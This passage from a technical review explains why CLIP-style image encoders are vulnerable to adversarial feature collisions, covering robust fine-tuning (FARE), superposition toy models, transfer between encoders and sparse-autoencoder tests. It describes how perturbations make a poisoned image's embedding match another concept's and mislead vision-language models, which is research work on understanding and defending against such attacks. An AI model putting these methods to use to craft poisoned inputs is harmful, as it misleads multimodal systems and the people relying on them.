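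Another possible reason is that CLIP's embeddings crowd into a narrow region. This explains why labels are so easy to change. In ImageBind, an image is only about 0.2 more similar to the right label than to a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues could almost always change the label with a similarity of 0.26 to the target. But hardly any of the pictures they generated from those embeddings showed the target, compared with 38% at a similarity of 0.37. Fooling a language model that takes embeddings as input may likewise require a closer match than changing a label does.

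A perturbation budget of 8/255 was enough to shift an embedding by 0.96. The embeddings have length one, so this is a turn of roughly 60 degrees. The tight clustering of photographs can't account for a movement that large.

Salman and colleagues guess that nothing in a transformer requires inputs to be similar in meaning for their embeddings to match, but they did not test this. Transformers are unlikely to be the main cause, because the first row of Zhao and colleagues' table shows that the ResNet version of CLIP was nearly as easy to steer.

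The remaining explanation is the simplest one, that the loss doesn't penalize sensitivity to pixels. Unlike the others, it is easy to test by intervention, because researchers can add the penalty and see what changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports a mild version of this test, in which fine-tuning encoders to give altered and original images similar embeddings made them more robust without making them less useful. Those alterations were ordinary ones that no attacker had optimized. The harder test uses the worst perturbation a search can find.

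### Robust fine-tuning as a test

The best-known method of this kind is FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, state its objective. Starting from a copy of CLIP's image encoder, training adjusts the weights of the new encoder F to minimize

Σ_i max_δ ‖F_CLIP(x_i) − F(x_i + δ)‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

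FARE trains a new encoder to keep its embedding of an image, even under the worst perturbation, close to the old encoder's embedding of the unperturbed image. This training uses no labels or captions. Since the new embeddings resemble the old ones, a vision-language model can use the new encoder without retraining. *Dithering Defense* (2026) says adversarial training is impractical for a frozen encoder partly because it requires retraining the whole model, a problem FARE tries to avoid.

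The objective bears directly on collisions. Suppose training succeeded so well that the distance in the formula never exceeded r, for any image and any allowed perturbation. Let D be the distance between the lighthouse and the windmill in the old encoder. The poison's new embedding lies within r of the old lighthouse embedding, and the windmill's new embedding lies within r of its old one. So

‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ ≥ D − 2r.

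If D is 1 and r is 0.2, no search can bring the two embeddings closer than 0.6. Exact collisions are possible only between images whose old embeddings were less than 2r apart. Real training lowers the average squared distance from the old embeddings, so it guarantees nothing about a particular image, but it tends to make collisions harder.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5 with its usual CLIP encoder and with two robust replacements, FARE and a related method called Sim-CLIP. Both had trained against perturbations of 4/255. The table gives scores for captions on the COCO photographs and for TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images:

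| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 31.0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 24.9 | 13.2 | 8.5 |

With the FARE encoder, captions kept 62% of their score under an attack of 4/255, compared with 11% for ordinary CLIP. Only the encoder differed, so its sensitivity to small pixel changes caused much of the vulnerability. FARE's protection was limited, since a harsher version of the 8/255 attack cut the caption score to 17.9 with FARE and 1.6 with CLIP.

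Without an attack, FARE lowered the model's caption score by 10% and its TextVQA score by 28%, and Sim-CLIP lowered the TextVQA score by 42%. Reading small text depends on fine detail, so we would expect TextVQA scores to fall more if some of the suppressed patterns were useful. The larger drop could also be a side effect of fine-tuning, for example if the images used contained little text.

These attacks aimed to make the model's answers wrong, which is easier than achieving a collision. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares six contrastive encoders under attacks with a chosen target. It separately measures similarity to the target in the embedding space and independent evidence of the target. At a large perturbation budget, the encoders from four robust fine-tuning methods scored between 3.3 and 5.0 on the evidence scale. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 at every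 budget, about the same as ordinary CLIP. Similarity and evidence were unrelated across the six encoders.

This agrees with the older result for ImageNet classifiers, in which a robust network's representation of an image matched the target's only once the image had begun to look like the target. An ordinary CLIP-style encoder can produce a near-perfect match when little else suggests the target is present. According to the study, this is weaker causal evidence than a matched training experiment, because the finished encoders it compares differ in more than their robustness.

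Robust fine-tuning does not distinguish features from bugs, though, because the FARE objective penalizes any movement of the embedding, whether the cause is a pattern found in real windmills or a meaningless quirk. Sharpness-aware minimization mainly removed bugs in Crawford and colleagues' classifiers, so applying it to a CLIP-style encoder and then measuring residual distance and transfer would be a more informative test.

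### How the accounts compare

Linear approximations work better on CLIP-style encoders than they did on older networks. Sabour and colleagues found that a linear approximation of Caffenet did not help produce a collision. For ImageBind's encoder, Salman and colleagues calculated how strongly the embedding responds to small changes in each direction, and the linear prediction agreed well with the measured response. A few directions dominated, and those that their search followed moved the embedding about 100 times as far as random ones did. The embedding also changed roughly in proportion to the distance covered along the straight path from a photograph to its colliding version. An encoder of this type may therefore be close to linear over the short distances that matter, and the formula for the smallest collision in a linear encoder is probably a fair guide to it. As before, linearity does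 not explain why those directions dominate.

Many collisions are fragile, as both the bug account and the non-robust feature account predict. Salman and colleagues found that their altered images were so much more sensitive to random noise than the originals that the difference could be used to detect them. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference to decide which images a defense should correct. JPEG compression cut the success of Zhang and colleagues' images from 100% to 5% on ImageBind, and *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to almost nothing by passing the images through a generative model first. A real photograph of the target would survive all of this, but few faint patterns of any kind would, and non-robust features are faint by definition. The near-total failure to transfer between ViT and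 ResNet encoders is better evidence for bugs, or at least for patterns that only one family uses.

If the attack worked mainly through features, an encoder that had nothing to do with it should still recognize the hidden concept. The results are mixed. Shadowcast's partial transfer and the advantage of photographs over texts as targets both fit this prediction. Zhao and colleagues looked for the target's meaning in the perturbations and found none, either by eye or with a captioning model. That test is not decisive, because *Natural Jammers* found that brittle detail can depend on its surroundings, and a perturbation shown alone has none. Huang and colleagues saw meaningful shapes, which grew clearer as they added encoders and as the attack became stronger. Many looked like buildings with scraps of writing, yet CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated things such as cheese. An encoder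 may therefore not associate a pattern with what a person sees in it, even when the pattern comes from training data and many encoders share it.

Transfer between architectures poses a more specific problem for the shortcut account of Li and colleagues. If the training method matters much more than the architecture, collisions should transfer easily between two encoders that both learned from captions with CLIP's loss. Zhang and colleagues found that they did not when one encoder was a ViT and the other a ResNet. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from ViT encoders affected ResNets, but those from ResNets did poorly against ViTs. Differences in training data may explain part of this, but a shared training method was clearly not enough to make a chosen concept transfer. An attacker who does not know the victim's encoder would have to worry about its architecture as well.

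## 2022 to 2026: collisions as interference between overlapping features

An image encoder has to distinguish far more concepts than its embedding has numbers. An embedding of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if every concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the explanation of collisions that grew out of this work, a small perturbation slightly changes many features at once, and because their directions overlap, the changes add up along the direction of a concept that is hardly present in the picture.

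A feature in this literature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. It need not predict any label. In the simplest model, feature i has a value x_i, which is zero on most inputs, and a direction w_i of length one. The embedding is the sum h = Σ x_i w_i, or h = Wx for short. To read feature i back, the network computes

w_i·h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j.

The sum on the right is interference from the other features, and it vanishes only if their directions are at right angles to w_i. On ordinary inputs it does little harm, because few features are present at once. Adding a small negative constant and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes most of what remains. But an attacker can make many features slightly nonzero at once. More training data would not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited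 data, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

### Five features in two dimensions

With two dimensions and five equally rare features, the toy model can settle on a pentagon. Take five unit vectors 72° apart, and let feature 1 stand for a lighthouse and feature 2 for a windmill. A pure lighthouse, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), has the embedding (1, 0). A pure windmill has the embedding (0.309, 0.951). The pseudoinverse formula for linear encoders gives the shortest perturbation that makes the first collide with the second:

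| Feature | Lighthouse | Perturbation | Poison | Windmill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lighthouse) | 1 | −0.276 | 0.724 | 0 |
| 2 (windmill) | 0 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.447 | −0.447 | 0 |

The poison's embedding is

0.724·(1, 0) + 0.276·(0.309, 0.951) + 0.447·(−0.809, 0.588) − 0.447·(0.309, −0.951) = (0.309, 0.951).

The lighthouse is still the strongest feature in the input, but the embedding is identical to that of a pure windmill. Later layers receive the same two numbers for both inputs, so adding a constant or applying a ReLU cannot separate them.

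The perturbation has a length of 0.743. If the five features had separate dimensions, a collision would require replacing the lighthouse with a windmill, a change of length 1.414. Most of the perturbation (72% of its squared length) is in features 3 and 5, which are unrelated to either concept. They help the attacker only because direction 3 is closer to the windmill than to the lighthouse, while direction 5 is closer to the lighthouse.

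Feature 5 ends up below zero, which is impossible in some models. If values can't be negative, the shortest perturbation that causes a collision is about 0.95 long, and the lighthouse ties with feature 3 as the strongest feature. Collisions between features whose directions are farther apart require longer perturbations. A collision with feature 3 or 4, whose directions are 144° from the lighthouse's, requires one of length 1.203.

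More generally, if k features are spread evenly over m dimensions, a typical collision is about √(m/k) times as long as it would be if each feature had its own dimension. This is the earlier argument from counting dimensions, with features in place of pixel values. But a real attacker changes pixels, not features, and the toy example doesn't show how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move each feature.

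### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress and reconstruct features, then attacked the models with perturbations up to a tenth as long as an average input. Making the features rarer led the models to pack more of them into each dimension. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. But the researchers hesitated to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

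The most serious objection critics raised in 2023 is that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network with more features may be more vulnerable because an attacker has more of them to exploit, whether or not they overlap. Critics also distrusted the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by m. Doubling the weights would quadruple it, even in networks whose predictions would not change. This objection does not apply to the toy model, which uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil its output, but the measure is unsuitable for most other networks.

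Another objection was that narrow layers should force more superposition, yet there is evidence that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones. But two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape, which would weaken the objection.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) uses a task that separates overlap from the number of features. The input has a block of values for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the input to m numbers, from which the network chooses among k classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one, as in the pentagon example.

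For this model they proved that the most effective perturbation of a given length from class a to class b is proportional to

Wᵀ(r_b − r_a),

where r_a and r_b are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. In the pentagon, this is also the direction of the shortest collision. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions.

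When Stevinson and colleagues gave their toy model as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another experiment, they forced the direction of one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, although the attacker was free to change them. This answers the main objection for the toy model, because a feature that does not overlap with the others is of no use to the attacker.

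Both the number of classes per dimension and the number of dimensions affected robustness. In models with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight, or four per dimension. In models with five dimensions and the same four classes per dimension, it was 33.5%.

Independent researchers repeated these experiments in 2026 and found the same trends. Their attacks matched the predicted direction almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1.00, probably because they continued the search after the first error. They also added a stricter comparison with random directions that happened to cause an error. These directions had an average similarity to the prediction of 0.64 in models with two dimensions but only 0.21 in models with 30, so the close match is much better evidence in the larger models.

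### When a collision transfers

Rotating all the directions in an encoder together may change every number in its embeddings, but it preserves the overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues proved that it also preserves the best perturbations. Two encoders with quite different embeddings can therefore share their collisions if they arrange their features in the same way.

In the pentagon example, a perturbation's effect depends on the order of the features. Suppose a second encoder also places the five features 72° apart, but in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. The perturbation in the table above has no effect on this encoder's embedding, because the contributions cancel exactly. The second encoder is as easy to attack as the first, but the attack requires a different perturbation.

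What could make separately trained encoders choose the same order? Elhage and colleagues had found that the arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together, and suggested that this might explain transfer. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea by training networks from different starting weights on data with three patterns of correlation. They measured how similar the arrangements were (1 means identical overlaps) and how often attacks transferred:

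| Which classes tend to occur together | Similarity of arrangement, six classes | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbors in a fixed order | 0.92 | 98% |

These transfer rates come from the paper's June 2026 revision. The first version reported a rise from 18% to 94%. The independent replication also found that both similarity and transfer increased with correlation.

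The interference account could explain why collisions often transfer only partially between encoders. Different sets of photographs contain many of the same correlations, but these may not fully determine how an encoder arranges its features. Unlike the explanation based on faint predictive patterns, the interference account allows two encoders to learn exactly the same features and still not share a collision.

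### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues also tested real image classifiers, but they had to engineer the superposition. In the first version of their work, they trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a bottleneck of 2 to 10 numbers, from which the network had to predict one of ten classes. Narrowing the bottleneck from 10 numbers to 2 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 81% to 54%. Accuracy under attack fell by a larger proportion, and attacks transferred better between networks with different starting weights. The perturbed images shifted the original transformer's class scores in a similar way, but not far enough to cause errors.

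The revision trained the classifier and the bottleneck together and added two architectures and three datasets. It examined how attacks involved classes other than the original and the target, and how well this matched the interference in the bottleneck. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the correlation between the two was 0.78 when the bottleneck held two numbers and 0.30 when it held ten. The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened in a ResNet-50 (from 0.80 to 0.33) and in an MLP-Mixer, which has no attention or large convolutions (from 0.70 to 0.15).

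The transformer's accuracy tells a less tidy story. The attack in this table had a budget of 2/255:

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Ordinary images | Blur, noise and other corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues infer that reduced capacity is not the only cause of the vulnerability, because it should have lowered all three accuracies together. But the last column is also hard to explain if superposition is the main cause. With ten numbers, the final layer has room for all ten classes, yet the network is hardly more robust. Accuracy under attack, as a share of accuracy on ordinary images, is lower with ten numbers (15%) than with two (20%), the reverse of the trend in the first version. The bottleneck seems to affect which perturbations work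 more than whether any do. Superposition in earlier layers could still cause the vulnerability, but this experiment did not measure it.

Large-scale pretraining removed the shared arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the bottleneck experiment with a transformer pretrained on about 15 million ImageNet images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and placed the ten classes about equally far apart, in an order that varied randomly with the starting weights. They suggest that the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had shared an arrangement because the same pairs of classes were hard for them to distinguish.

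### Vulnerability without superposition

Adversarial examples can occur without interference. In the first version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network learned to represent each number by sine and cosine waves at a few frequencies, and these features were all at right angles to one another. Small perturbations still fooled the network by distorting the waves.

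For the sum 0 + 0, PGD found a successful perturbation of length 0.17. The researchers then built one without a search, from waves at the frequencies the network had learned, and it needed a length of only 0.22. A perturbation that changed a single input value needed a length of 0.97. None of the attacks worked on networks that had learned other frequencies, so this weakness was as specific to one network as Nakkiran's bugs. After training that guarantees robustness against small changes, attacks had to be larger to succeed, but they still exploited the same frequencies.

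### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlapping features make networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as high after adversarial training as after ordinary training. However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

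Nobody knows the true features of a real network, but a sparse autoencoder can estimate them. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and these directions serve as the estimated features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 classifiers of ImageNet pictures. With the same number of active directions allowed, the reconstruction was more accurate for more robust classifiers, as we would expect if robust classifiers have fewer features in superposition. PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it by only 2%.

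Both results fit the account, but neither measures overlap. Activity that varies along fewer dimensions is easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may also activate many spurious features when given perturbed ones. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they could not say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

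Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary. If feature i accounts for a share p_i of the total activity, the effective number of features is

exp( −Σ_i p_i log p_i ),

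which equals n when n features are equally active. On tasks with ten classes, adversarial training lowered this number by up to 60%. On tasks with two classes, it raised the number to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and those without it by dropping some. If so, reducing superposition is not the only way to make a network robust. They caution that their feature count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is useful mainly for comparisons. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability but don't establish how common the mechanism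 is in deep networks.

### Interference and non-robust features

Interference may explain how a network comes to have non-robust features instead of replacing them as an explanation. The windmill score in the pentagon is

w₂·h = x₂ + 0.309(x₁ + x₃) − 0.809(x₄ + x₅).

Small changes to several other features can reverse this score, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. It also resembles Goh's combination of a useful part and a fragile part that is irrelevant to the label. Superposition would explain why a network mixes them, because the network has too few dimensions to represent the two parts separately.

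Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference also explains the mislabeled datasets, because attacks contain mixtures of useful features. The pentagon bears this out for random labels. Suppose someone makes inputs of all five kinds collide with a windmill and labels them "windmill". Averaged over the five starting points, the perturbation is

0.4 × (0.309, 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809).

The windmill feature rises most because each direction overlaps most with itself. If the other four labels get the same treatment, a new classifier that compares an input with each label's average will recognize pure windmills, even if it stores every feature in a separate dimension.

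The example does not reproduce the stricter result with deterministic labels. If every input labeled "windmill" started as a lighthouse, its visible lighthouse feature would be 0.724 and its windmill feature only 0.276, so the same classifier would classify real lighthouses as windmills. But in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the perturbations outweighed the visible objects. Interference alone may therefore be too weak to explain that result, although a deep network could learn from such inputs in other ways.

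In the non-robust feature account, a poison's perturbation contains a faint pattern common to windmill photographs. A collision that relies on interference instead adds a little of the windmill and more of several unrelated concepts whose directions happen to overlap with the windmill's. A second encoder would respond to these concepts as it does to windmills only if its directions overlapped in a similar way.

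The toy models also cannot explain why training would make features respond strongly to small pixel changes, because in them an attacker can change features directly. The older account at least offers a possible explanation.

### What interference predicts for CLIP

CLIP has to represent any concept that appears in captions, so it should be a good candidate for superposition. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that individual units in a small CLIP model respond to several unrelated things, while the autoencoder features capture narrower attributes, such as blond hair or a water background. This suggests superposition but does not prove it. As Shi and colleagues note, features at right angles to one another can also produce mixed units if their directions do not line up with the units.

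One autoencoder for a CLIP model with 768 dimensions has 49,152 features, or 64 per dimension. If CLIP really had all of these features, spread evenly, a typical collision would need only √(1/64), or an eighth, of the change it would need if each feature had its own dimension. This figure is only an illustration, because the autoencoder's developer chose the number of features, which is not a count of the features in CLIP.

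Under this account, collisions in CLIP should be easy, especially between concepts whose directions are close, and should transfer best between encoders that arrange their concepts alike. Many of the same concepts appear together in internet captions, which could lead CLIP-style encoders to arrange them similarly. But Zhang and colleagues' collisions failed to transfer between ViT and ResNet encoders, so either the arrangements differ or something else prevents transfer. The pretrained transformer's random order is another reason for doubt, though ten well-separated classes may be a poor guide to thousands of overlapping concepts.

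Training CLIP to match captions more accurately would not necessarily help, since the encoder might pack in more concepts. Robust fine-tuning would have to rearrange the concepts, drop some of them or weaken their response to pixel changes. Robust encoders score lower on unperturbed images, which would fit a loss of concepts but could have other explanations.

No published experiment seems to have used sparse autoencoders to test whether interference causes feature collisions in CLIP. The closest is a preliminary study by Stevinson and colleagues, which used 10,000 pictures that a CLIP encoder misclassified after changes of up to about 5/255. These attacks only had to cause a wrong label, not match another picture's embedding. The researchers replaced the encoder's activity in one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The attacks still worked on 98% to 99% of the pictures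 when the replaced layer was one of three earlier ones, and on 89% when it was the last, so the reconstruction preserved most of what the attacks relied on. The researchers also compared which features were active before and after the attacks, but they described this as exploratory and did not test whether overlaps between features predicted the changes.

A direct test would have to examine layers before the one where the embeddings match, because an autoencoder extracts identical features from identical embeddings. If interference causes the collision, many features unrelated to windmills should change slightly in those earlier layers, by amounts that depend on how far each feature pushes the embedding from lighthouse to windmill. If the poison instead mainly contains a real windmill pattern, features that also respond to ordinary windmill photographs should account for most of that shift.
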